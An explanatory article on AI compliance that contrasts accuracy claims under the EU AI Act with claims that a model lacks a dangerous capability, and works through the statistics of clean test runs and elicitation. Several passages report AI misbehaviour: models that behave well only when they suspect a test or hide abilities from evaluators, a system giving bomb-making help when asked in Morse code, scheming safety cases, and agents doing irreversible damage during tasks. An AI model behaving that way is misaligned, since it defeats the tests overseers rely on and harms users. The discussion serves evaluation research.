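# Proving a Property versus Ruling Out a Capability in AI Compliance

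## Two kinds of compliance claim

AI compliance means showing that an AI system or model meets the rules that apply to it. Some of these rules are laws, such as the European Union's AI Act of 2024, and others are policies that AI companies write for themselves and publish. Tests supply much of the evidence for both, but the claims they have to support can differ greatly. Suppose a firm sells software that labels photographs of skin as melanoma or harmless, and wants to show that it is right 95% of the time. The firm can run the software on photographs that doctors have already diagnosed and count the correct answers. The developer of a large language model who wants to show that the model cannot help a novice make a weapon has no comparable set of test cases, because the claim covers anything a novice might type, in any wording, over any number of attempts and with any other software attached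 to the model.

The skin-image firm makes a property claim, which is a claim that a system meets a stated level of something measurable, such as accuracy. The model developer makes an absence claim, which is a claim that a model cannot do a specified dangerous thing. Ruling out a capability means establishing an absence claim. European product law mostly requires property claims, while the safety policies of the leading AI developers depend on absence claims.

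### From ethics guidelines to legal requirements

The property claims in European law derive from a list of ethical aims. In April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel of independent experts appointed by the European Commission, presented its guidelines for trustworthy AI. According to the handbook entry *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI by High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, one chapter sets out ethical principles based on fundamental rights, and the next turns those principles into seven requirements for AI systems to meet throughout their life cycle. *Recital 27* of the AI Act's preamble, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the seven, which are not binding: human oversight, technical robustness, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability.

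The Commission proposed a regulation in 2021, and the final text appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024, according to *AI Act implementation timeline* (Marcelin and Killmayer, 2025), written for the European Parliament's research service. Another passage of the preamble, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 7*, explicitly links the guidelines to the law by stating that the common rules for high-risk AI systems should take the guidelines into account.

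Unlike the guidelines, the Act specifies which systems the requirements apply to and who has to meet them. They apply to high-risk systems, and responsibility falls on the provider, the company that develops a system and places it on the market. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, explain that a system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. Its use may be listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers areas such as education, law enforcement and public services. Or it may be a product, or a safety component of one, that existing EU safety law already requires an outside body to check before sale, as with MRI scanners.

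Providers of such systems have to manage risks, use suitable data, keep documentation and logs, inform users, make human oversight possible, and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Most of the 2019 list is recognisable in these requirements, though societal and environmental well-being has no article of its own. The items that remain are largely ones an engineer might be able to measure or an auditor could inspect.

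### Conformity assessment and harmonised standards

Conformity assessment is the procedure by which a provider or an outside body shows that a product meets legal requirements. The provider must first draw up technical documentation that demonstrates compliance. Who then examines the case depends on the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, the provider checks its own work for most of the uses in Annex III. Under the steps in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies its quality management system, examines its technical documentation against the legal requirements, and checks the design and development process. Providers of biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces, can check their own work only if they have fully applied the relevant standards. Otherwise, a notified body, which is an outside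 organisation officially designated for the task, assesses the system. AI inside a regulated product follows the existing procedure for that product, with the AI requirements added.

A provider who substantially modifies a system needs a new assessment, unless the provider planned and documented the changes in advance. The finding therefore applies to a particular design.

The Act sets no numerical thresholds for accuracy or robustness. It leaves most of the technical detail to harmonised standards. Those who follow these European technical standards gain a presumption of conformity once the EU has cited the standards in its Official Journal. According to the European Commission, the presumption shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, who must then disprove conformity. A provider may ignore the standards and show compliance another way, but it does not get the presumption.

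The Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023, but they missed the first deadline of 30 April 2025. The Commission later expected the first standards in 2026, with its own review to follow. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its preamble cites the missing standards and guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. No provider has therefore had to defend an accuracy figure under these rules yet. Other parts of the Act kept their timetable, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows the general application date of 2 August 2026 unchanged. A high-risk system already on the market before its date falls under the new duties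 only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

### Threshold policies and their if-then form

Absence claims enter compliance through a different kind of document. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 to address risks that did not yet exist but might appear quickly. The announcement of the policy's third version (Anthropic, 2026) describes the original principle as one of conditional, or if-then, commitments. If a model exceeded a certain capability level, such as knowledge of biology that could help someone make dangerous weapons, the company should introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which the developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards.

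OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and by 2025 more companies had frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a SaferAI study, assessed twelve companies, including Microsoft, Cohere and G42. It states the if-then form in risk-management terms. A key risk indicator is a measurable proxy for the level of risk, and a key control indicator is a measurable proxy for how well the safeguards work. When the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach a matching one. Stelling and colleagues hold that the framework should commit the company to pausing development or deployment if it cannot get its safeguards to that level.

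Under an if-then commitment, a developer needs to show that a model lacks a capability only when it wants to release the model without the stricter safeguards, because that decision depends on the "if" condition being false. A developer that applies the strongest safeguards to every model does not need to know whether a model crosses the threshold.

Governments have begun to build on these voluntary policies. In the EU, makers of general-purpose models with systemic risk can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires a framework that meets set criteria. Under California's SB 53, large frontier developers must publish a framework and can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate it. Stelling and colleagues add that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation.

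Ruling out a capability is difficult partly because the thresholds are often vague. A property claim includes a specific level, such as 95%. But all twelve companies in the study scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and their thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Without a measurable threshold, a developer can hardly show that a model is below it. The study scored the commitments in the companies' documents, which may differ from what the companies do.

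Anthropic reports a related difficulty in practice, when some of its models came close to thresholds and the company could not say with confidence whether they had passed them. The third version of its policy still maps capabilities to safeguards, but as a recommendation for the whole industry, and separately lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do.

### One success against every possible attempt

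To say that a model has an ability is to say that it can do a certain thing under some conditions. One success proves it. If a tester finds a prompt and a set of tools with which the model completes the task, the thousand failures that came before do not count against the finding. (The model may still be unreliable at the task, but that is a further question.)

An absence claim must hold under all conditions, including every prompt, every tool a user might connect, every way of retraining the model within the user's means, and every user of the kind the policy is concerned with. A thousand failed attempts to elicit the ability test only some of those conditions. They can put an upper limit on how often the ability would appear under the same test conditions, but someone who wants the dangerous result has no reason to keep to them.

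CeSIA's *Limitations*, part of a textbook on AI safety, states that evaluations can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot conclusively prove that it lacks one. When a model fails a test, it may be unable to do the task, or the testers may not have found the way to get it done. OpenAI's GPT-4 at first appeared unable to play the video game Minecraft, but it played effectively once researchers wrapped it in supporting software. Researchers at Google DeepMind gave the company's Gemini model a grammar book and a dictionary of Kalamang, a language with about a hundred speakers, and it could then translate from the language, which was probably absent from its training data. Without those books, Gemini might well have failed the test, leading the testers to a wrong conclusion about what it could do.

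The 95% claim differs from both of these. No single answer can prove or refute it, because it is about the rate of correct answers over the cases the software is meant for, and it allows five mistakes in a hundred. The weapon claim allows no exceptions, so one novice who gets the help refutes it.

A single success shows that a model has crossed a threshold only if the test is the dangerous task itself, which it seldom is. Anthropic says that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the same results are not a strong argument that the risk is high. Passing a knowledge test proves that the model has the knowledge tested, but not that a person could use it to do harm.

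One can sometimes prove that a system lacks a capability. The skin software can print only two labels, so it cannot write instructions for a weapon. Such a proof is difficult for a model that accepts almost any text and can produce almost any text in reply.

### Average case and worst case

Whether a claim asserts a presence or an absence is separate from how many failures it tolerates, although discussions often conflate the two. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) puts them on different axes. One runs from demonstrating what a system can do to demonstrating what nobody can make it do. The other runs from average performance to the worst outcomes, where rare failures may cause most of the damage. Navaie writes about the standards researchers should hold one another to, not legal duties, but the distinction fits compliance claims well.

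The two examples from the start of this section differ in two ways. "Right 95% of the time" is a claim that a good property is present on average, while "Cannot help a novice make a weapon" is a claim that a bad one is absent even in the worst case. The other two combinations are also possible. A firm might claim that its skin software gives the right answer however someone tampers with the image, within stated limits. This is a property claim about the worst case, and it is much harder to support than one about the average. A developer might report that a model gave dangerous help in only 1% of hostile attempts. This figure is an average over the attempts the testers happened to make, although it resembles a claim of absence. Navaie warns about studies that set out to show that a hazard is absent and then report mean performance under attack.

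Navaie argues that for a safety claim, a score of 99.9% is less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed, because the claim has to exclude those cases. He draws a comparison with civil aviation, where designers aim for a probability of catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight-hour. He takes from aviation the principle that the evidence should be stronger when the possible failure is worse and less reversible, but he does not propose the same figure for AI, which lacks the accident records and well-understood failure modes behind it. Even with stronger evidence, he holds, no finite set of tests can give comprehensive assurance for a general-purpose system.

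### Different objects, and some overlap

The two regimes mostly govern different things. Marcelin and Killmayer describe the AI Act as regulating AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. The provider of a high-risk system states its intended purpose, and testers can use that purpose to decide what to sample, such as photographs of skin taken the way users will take them. A general-purpose model comes with no such list of cases to test. This accounts for much of the difference in difficulty between property claims and absence claims.

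The two kinds of claim overlap in places, however. The requirements for high-risk systems address vulnerability to attack as well as poor accuracy, and a claim that a system withstands attackers is partly a claim about what no attacker can do. The Digital Omnibus also adds a rule that comes close to requiring an absence claim. From 2 December 2026, the Act prohibits placing on the market an AI system that generates intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, if such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to "reliably prevent" it. The preamble softens this demand by accepting measures that sufficiently reduce the likelihood of such output. Compliance depends on the safeguards, and providers remain free to develop the underlying technical ability.

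Threshold policies also contain property claims. Anthropic switched on its stricter safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025. These include classifiers, programs that screen what users send and what the model returns to block dangerous content. A tester can count how often a classifier catches such content in a given set of examples, much as the skin-image firm counts correct diagnoses. But to show that no determined user can get past the classifier, the tester would again have to account for every possible attempt.

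## What a finite number of tests can show

Suppose the skin-image firm tests its software on 1,000 diagnosed photographs and the software labels 950 correctly. The observed accuracy is 95%, but another 1,000 photographs of the same kind would probably give a slightly different count, perhaps 943 or 958. The firm's claim concerns all the photographs the software will process, but the test covers only a sample. A confidence interval shows how far the true accuracy could plausibly be from the observed 95%.

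### From 950 correct answers to an interval

To calculate the interval, a statistician treats each photograph as an independent draw with the same chance p of a correct answer. Over n draws, the observed rate varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 0.7 percentage points when p is 0.95 and n is 1,000. About 95% of samples have an observed rate within 1.96 standard deviations of the true rate, so the textbook interval runs from 93.6% to 96.4%. Wilson's method, which works better near 0% and 100%, gives 93.5% to 96.2%. The 95% confidence level is a property of the method, meaning that if many firms calculated intervals this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

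The 950 correct answers support a claim of "about 95%" but not "at least 95%", since software with a true rate of 94% would do as well or better about one time in ten. To claim at least 95% with the usual 5% risk of error, the firm would need 962 correct answers. It can also narrow the interval by collecting more photographs, but halving the width takes four times as many.

The textbook formula relies on the central limit theorem, which describes how averages behave in large samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova accept the formula for benchmarks with thousands of questions but warn that it fails on the small, specialised ones now common for language models. For example, if a system answers 20 questions out of 20 correctly, the formula gives a standard deviation of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty.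 The same problem arises when a system never succeeds, as often happens in tests for dangerous abilities, so those results need another calculation.

### When every trial is clean

A series of tests is clean if the dangerous behaviour or ability never appears in it. If it appears with probability p in each trial, the chance that n independent trials are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean series, the upper bound on p at 95% confidence is the value at which that chance is 5%, because any higher p would produce a clean series less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which for large n is close to −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 medical article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand on interpreting zero numerators.

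After 300 clean trials, then, the true rate may still be 1%. An ability that succeeds once in 1,000 tries would stay hidden in 74% of such series, since 0.999³⁰⁰ is about 0.74. A user who made 1,000 attempts at the same task would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Kaur gives the chance of a clean series for a wider range of rates and test sizes:

| True rate per trial | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
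|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A small number of tests can also miss fairly common failures. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports how often AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, do irreversible damage while working. The most capable model in the study did such damage in 5 of 32 runs of one task, which gives an interval for the true rate of 5.3% to 32.8%. At the observed rate, an auditor who ran the task once would miss the problem 84% of the time, and would need 18 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

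A strict absence claim requires a rate of exactly zero, but the upper bound stays above zero however many clean trials a tester adds. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, prove that this obstacle is general for strict claims. Their tester may ask a system any questions, in any order, but cannot look inside it. One system answers everything correctly, while another fails only on a hidden block of inputs. A tester who never hits the block gets identical answers from both. There are about 1.1 trillion possible inputs of 40 binary digits. If the block holds 1,001 of them, a million queries have less than a one in a thousand chance of finding it. The faulty system can be simple, because two simple comparisons are enough to pick out the block.

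The proof covers Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. Wu and colleagues expect a similar result for neural networks but do not prove one. They also describe an exception, a family of functions in which any incorrect member gives the wrong answer on exactly half of all inputs, so twenty random questions would almost certainly expose it. A tester would need to know of some comparable regularity in a language model before clean answers to some questions could guarantee clean answers to the rest. But the tester can estimate average accuracy from random sampling alone, without knowing how the system works inside.

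### Replacing "never" with a rate

Testers can make an absence claim provable by weakening it from "the model never succeeds" to "the model succeeds less often than some threshold rate." In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi turn the weaker claim into a one-sided hypothesis test. The tester starts by assuming that the model succeeds at the threshold rate or above, and rejects that assumption only if there are too few successes to be consistent with it. The burden of proof is therefore on whoever claims the capability is absent.

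For a threshold of 1% and a 5% risk of error, the tester needs 299 trials with no successes, 473 with at most one, or 628 with at most two. The longer tests have more statistical power, meaning they are more likely to clear a model that really is below the threshold. A model whose true rate is 0.1% would pass the 299-trial version 74% of the time and the 628-trial version 97% of the time. Clearing this model would be right if society can tolerate a success rate just under 1%, but a dangerous mistake if one success in 1,000 is already too many. The right threshold cannot be determined by statistics, and developers' policies seldom specify one.

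With fewer than 299 trials, no result can establish a rate below 1%. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 37% chance of no successes in 100 trials. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations reporting negative results were underpowered for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. This means that the evaluations ran too few trials to support the conclusion; it does not suggest that the models have the abilities in question. The finding also depends on the rates that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi read into the policy claims. The website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, lists their work as an abstract and names no track or workshop, so the finding deserves less weight than one from a full paper in the conference proceedings, such as that of Wu and colleagues.

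Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also propose reducing the number of trials through sequential analysis, in which the tester decides after each result whether to continue. The method began in ballistics testing for the US Department of Defense, according to the Institute for Defense Analyses' *case study on applying sequential analyses in operational testing*. The version Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use, the sequential probability ratio test, compares two candidate rates after every trial. If those rates are 1% and 0.1%, for example, each clean trial multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 1.009, and each success divides them by ten. If the tester stops when the evidence reaches 19 to 1 in either direction, a series with no successes ends after 326 trials. One success adds about 254 clean trials to the number needed to favour the lower rate by 19 to 1. A model at the lower rate would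 need roughly 400 trials on average, compared with 628 in the fixed test above. This is consistent with the average reduction of up to 40% that they report when the ability is truly absent.

A developer who tests for several dangerous abilities has more chances to clear a model wrongly. If a model sat exactly at the threshold for ten unrelated abilities, ten tests with a 5% risk each would wrongly clear it on at least one 40% of the time. The Bonferroni correction, one of two that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive, divides the permitted risk by the number of tests. With ten abilities and a 1% threshold, this raises the number of clean trials required for each ability from 299 to 528.

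*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), which concerns experiments on whether models help people do harm, advises against strict corrections of this kind because they can hide real risks. The two recommendations are compatible because the tests start from opposite assumptions. Those experiments assume that the model has no harmful effect, so a strict correction makes it harder to conclude that there is one. When a test instead assumes that the ability is present, the same correction makes it harder to conclude that the model lacks the ability. The paper also recommends at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect of concern, since in this field missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm.

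### Kaur's evidential ceiling

A regulator may also want to know how far a clean result should change her estimate of the risk. Kaur measures this with a likelihood ratio, the probability of a result if the risk is elevated divided by its probability if the risk is acceptable. Multiplying the earlier odds that the risk is elevated by this ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. Kaur's "evidential ceiling" is the largest factor by which a single result can move the odds within a fixed testing budget.

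Her main example uses 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests. The elevated harm rate is 0.1% and the acceptable rate is half that, matching the 50% reduction that safety reports most often claim. The probability of getting no harmful answers in 520 prompts is 59% at the elevated rate and 77% at the acceptable one, so the likelihood ratio is 0.77. After such a result, a regulator who began with even odds would lower her estimate of the chance of elevated risk from 50% to about 44%.

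The number of trials needed for a stronger conclusion follows from the same ratio. Let p be the elevated rate, r the acceptable rate as a fraction of it, and τ the factor by which the odds must shrink. Then, for rare harms,

n ≈ −ln τ / (p(1 − r)).

At an elevated rate of 1%, with r at one half, 138 clean prompts halve the odds, 458 cut them to a tenth, and 915 cut them to a hundredth. A harm that is ten times rarer needs about ten times as many prompts. Kaur derives τ from how bad each kind of mistake is. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release a hundred times worse than an unnecessary delay should require the odds to fall to a hundredth. That takes 915 clean prompts at an elevated rate of 1%, but more than 92,000 at one in 10,000.

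Given a maximum number of trials, the formula also gives the harm rate below which no feasible benchmark can help. Kaur assumes that at most 100,000 independent trials are feasible and requires only that a clean result halve the odds. This puts the boundary at about 1.4 in 100,000, or one harmful answer in 72,000. She argues that for any rarer harm, developers should stop enlarging their benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. She does not claim that help with biological or other weapons falls below the boundary, because nobody has measured those rates well. A developer with the budget for more trials could lower the boundary in proportion.

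Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs and is the sole author of this preprint, which she describes as mathematically elementary. Anyone can check the formulas, but the harm rates she uses in them are assumptions. She regards only the broad pattern as robust, namely that current benchmarks are adequate for a harm rate of 1% and inadequate for one in 10,000.

### When a clean result outweighs a failure

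Kaur finds, counterintuitively, that above a certain harm rate a clean run is stronger evidence than a run with one harmful answer. When 520 prompts are used to compare an elevated rate with half that rate, this holds if the elevated rate is above 0.133%. At 1%, a clean run shifts the odds by a factor of about 14, and a run with one harmful answer shifts them by a factor of about 7.

A harm rate of 1% should produce about five harmful answers in 520 prompts, so seeing none is surprising. Seeing only one is also fewer than expected, so it too favours the safer hypothesis, though less strongly. According to Kaur's formulas, a single failure begins to favour safety at a harm rate of about 0.27%, twice the crossing rate of 0.133% at which the two results carry equally strong evidence. Between those rates, a single failure counts against the safer hypothesis, but a clean run is stronger evidence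 for it. Below 0.133%, the single failure is the stronger evidence. At one in 10,000, it carries about 26 times as much evidence as a clean run, measured in bits (the logarithm of the likelihood ratio).

All of this concerns how often a model does something harmful. A single success refutes the claim that a model cannot do it at all, but Kaur finds that tests without a success are almost no evidence for that claim, however many are run, because a model with a rare ability would seldom show it.

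Showing that one model is safer than another takes more data than putting an upper bound on one model's harm rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, a developer needs about 3,700 prompts for each model. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the chance is 22.6%. So a developer that finds no significant difference between two models on a benchmark of that size has learned little about whether one is twice as harmful as the other.

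### Independent trials and representative inputs

The calculations above assume that trials are independent. Benchmark writers often produce many variants of a few templates, and a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse others from the same template. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ measures how similar answers within a family are. With families of 25 and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, and 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. The upper bound after a clean run rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide and recommends modeling the dependence directly for formal reports.

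Her example of unclear counting is the model card (a published summary of tests) that Anthropic issued for Claude 2 in 2023. Anthropic gave the model 328 harmful prompts, sampled five responses to each, and counted four prompts with a response worse than a fixed refusal. Four out of 328 gives an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. Users receive individual responses, but readers can't calculate the rate per response because Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

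The problem is worse with human attackers. According to Kaur, an expert who tries a hundred prompts, choosing each in light of the last answer, has completed one trial. For a second, the developer needs a different person who starts over without shared notes. Whole tests can also overlap. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's written argument that a model lacked the awareness and stealth it would need to pursue hidden aims. The reviewers question DeepMind's treatment of its tests as independent, since several measured overlapping abilities.

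Even independent trials describe only the kind of input that the tester drew. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a publication of the US standards agency NIST, separates benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. According to ExecutiveGov, benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is an estimate for a wider population of similar questions. If the skin-image firm sells its software to clinics with quite different patients and cameras, it needs samples from each clinic. Wu and colleagues show that the total number of samples needed grows in proportion to the number of settings if the settings have nothing in common, and much more slowly if they overlap.

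Nobody can draw a random sample of the requests that future attackers will make. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 questions from real chatbot users. The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the users' questions. She warns that this comparison covers only ordinary use, and she knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check the benchmarks against. A clean run therefore sets no limit on harm in deployment unless the tester can argue that the test inputs resemble those in deployment. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to people who asked in Morse code. Researchers discovered this only after the system's release, and a plain-English benchmark of any size could have missed it.

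### Why more trials cannot repair weak elicitation

Morse code is one of many conditions testers might leave out of elicitation, the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and effort they use to try to get a model's best performance. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in one attempt out of five when it has a certain tool, and once in a million attempts without it. A team that doesn't think of the tool and runs 10,000 trials has a 99% chance of seeing no successes. It can then correctly report a rate below 0.03% under its own conditions. A user who thinks of the tool has a better than even chance of success within four attempts. With the tool, the team would have needed 14 trials for a 95% chance of seeing the ability.

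Extra trials reduce sampling error, the luck of which cases came up. They do nothing about a method that looks in the wrong place, and they make the wrong answer look more precise. Kaur expresses this by treating the harm rate as a joint product of the model and the test procedure. Let q₁ be the chance that a procedure brings out the harm when the risk is elevated, and q₀ the chance when it is acceptable. The likelihood ratio of n clean trials is then

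((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀))ⁿ.

If the procedure is too weak to bring out the ability in a model that has it, q₁ equals q₀ and the fraction is 1. Since 1 raised to any power is 1, repeating the trial any number of times provides no evidence about whether the model has the ability.

Better elicitation changes the fraction itself. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a skilled attack campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, so a single failed campaign cuts the odds of danger to a ninth of their previous value. Getting the same reduction from a passive benchmark with an elevated rate of 0.1% would take about 4,400 prompts. The campaign must also succeed much less often against acceptable models than against dangerous ones. If it succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, even five failed campaigns would provide slightly less evidence than the single failure in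 the first case.

The statistical upper bound from a clean series holds only for the conditions of the test, so it doesn't conflict with *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), which lists an inability to establish upper bounds on capabilities among the basic limits of testing. Extending the bound to a capability requires an assumption about how abilities show up in tests. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* that every benchmark score already involves such an assumption, even when the people reporting it present it as a simple measurement.

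The assumption of a fixed rate is especially doubtful if a model can recognise a test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) works through a naive argument in which a malicious model misbehaves on 1% of inputs at random. About a thousand clean tests would then reduce the probability of malice from 50% to less than 1 in 20,000. But the calculation would prove nothing about a model that behaved well whenever it suspected a test, because such a model would pass however many tests it was given.

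Testers can measure how well their procedure elicits an ability by trying it on a positive control, a reference model that they know has the ability. If the procedure brings out the ability in 18 of 20 attempts on the reference model and in none of 20 on the new one, that is some evidence that the new model lacks it. If the procedure fails on both, it does not work. The control can make the procedure look stronger than it is when the new model hides its abilities and the reference model does not. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models, but almost none report how often their procedures succeed on them.

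## Measured accuracy as evidence of conformity

The skin-image firm can check every answer against a doctor's diagnosis, but the AI Act still leaves the firm to decide which errors to count and how many to accept.

### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their life cycle. In machine learning, accuracy usually means the share of predictions that are correct, but the Act uses the word more broadly. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that the Commission, in its request for standards, defines accuracy as a system's capability to perform the task it was designed for and warns against confusing this with statistical accuracy. A system could be right most of the time and still fall short of Article 15 if its few errors make it unfit for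 its purpose.

The provider reports accuracy to two audiences. Authorities and notified bodies can examine the technical documentation, which has to list the metrics, justify them for the system, and give the expected accuracy overall and for particular people or groups. Article 15(3) requires the provider to declare the accuracy levels and relevant metrics in the instructions for use, which go to deployers, the organisations that use the system. A hospital that buys the skin software should therefore be able to find out what the 95% refers to, and it then has to monitor how the software performs.

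None of this specifies what level is "appropriate". Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, but in early 2026 Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues were unsure whether anyone was developing them, and knew of no guidelines or case law on what level is appropriate. A provider that misjudges the level risks a fine of up to €15 million.

### The accuracy standard in late 2026

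The harmonised standard that should help with this has a new number. The draft prEN 18229-2 ("prEN" marks a European standard in preparation) used to cover both accuracy and robustness. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expected it to set out how to select, measure and validate accuracy metrics, and what to document. According to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation helps to produce, the working group had a final version in February 2026 and was about to send it to the Commission before the public enquiry, in which national members comment and vote.

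By July, however, Luxembourg's standards body listed prEN 18229-2 as a standard on transparency in Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026). A separate draft, prEN 18229-4, now covers accuracy. The German standards body, DIN, gives 4 August 2026 as the start of that project on its project page, *AI trustworthiness framework*, and gives the same date for a separate Part 5 on robustness. The parts are easy to confuse because DIN's page for Part 2 still has "Accuracy and robustness" in its title, although it describes transparency.

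The published scope of Part 4, as given in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, is only two sentences long. It covers terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance on accuracy for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market. The drafters can presumably reuse much of the text from February, but in early October 2026 the standard is still in preparation, about fourteen months before the duties for the uses in Annex III begin.

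A related standard, on quality management systems, is further along. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announces it as the first published standard in support of the Act. ETUC reported that the draft had failed to win enough votes in the enquiry that closed in January and had attracted 1,288 comments. Its publication shows that an early setback need not delay a standard for long. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, lists it as applying as a harmonised standard from 14 October 2026.

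Under the European Commission's standardisation request, the presumption of conformity extends only to the legal requirements that a standard covers. A firm that follows EN 18286 can show that it has proper procedures for developing and testing its software, but it still has to show that the software is accurate enough.

### Four choices behind an accuracy figure

Even a finished accuracy standard would probably not set a score for the firm to reach. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices behind any accuracy figure: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on, and what score to accept. They call these choices "techno-normative" because each is a technical decision that also determines which errors matter most.

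One example is a skin-cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program could reach a similar score by always reporting that there is none. If two photographs in every 1,000 show melanoma, such a program is right 99.8% of the time but never finds a case.

The same problem could affect the firm's 950 correct answers out of 1,000. Suppose 50 of the photographs show melanoma. The table compares three imaginary programs on this test. Recall is the share of melanomas that a program finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

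| Program | Melanomas missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "harmless" | 50 | 0 | 95% | 0% | none | 0 |
| Cautious | 5 | 45 | 95% | 90% | 50% | 0.64 |
| Sparing | 23 | 7 | 97% | 54% | 79% | 0.64 |

The useless program and the cautious one are equally accurate, and the sparing program is more accurate than both. A missed melanoma and a false alarm lower accuracy equally, although the first can leave a cancer untreated and the second usually leads to an unnecessary examination and some anxiety. The firm could instead count each missed melanoma as U false alarms. The cautious program then has a total penalty of 5U + 45 and the sparing one 23U + 7, so the cautious program is better whenever U is above about 2.1. Most patients would surely put U much higher. But Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that using any such factor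 is ethically controversial, because it assumes that one can weigh a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service.

Balancing several metrics raises the same issue. The cautious and sparing programs have identical F1 scores, yet one misses 5 melanomas and the other 23. A variant of the F-score can be set to favour recall or precision, but the setting's effect is non-linear, so an auditor would struggle to work out afterwards how much weight the developer gave each. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues therefore see advantages in reporting the metrics separately. The Act explicitly requires separate accuracy figures for groups of people, but not for different metrics.

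The choice of test data can change the result just as much. In the test above, 5% of the photographs show melanoma. If the firm sells the cautious program for screening the general public, where the figure might be 0.2%, the program would find 180 of the 200 melanomas in 100,000 photographs and raise about 4,700 false alarms. Its precision would fall from 50% to under 4%, even though it would still find the same share of melanomas and raise false alarms on the same share of other photographs.

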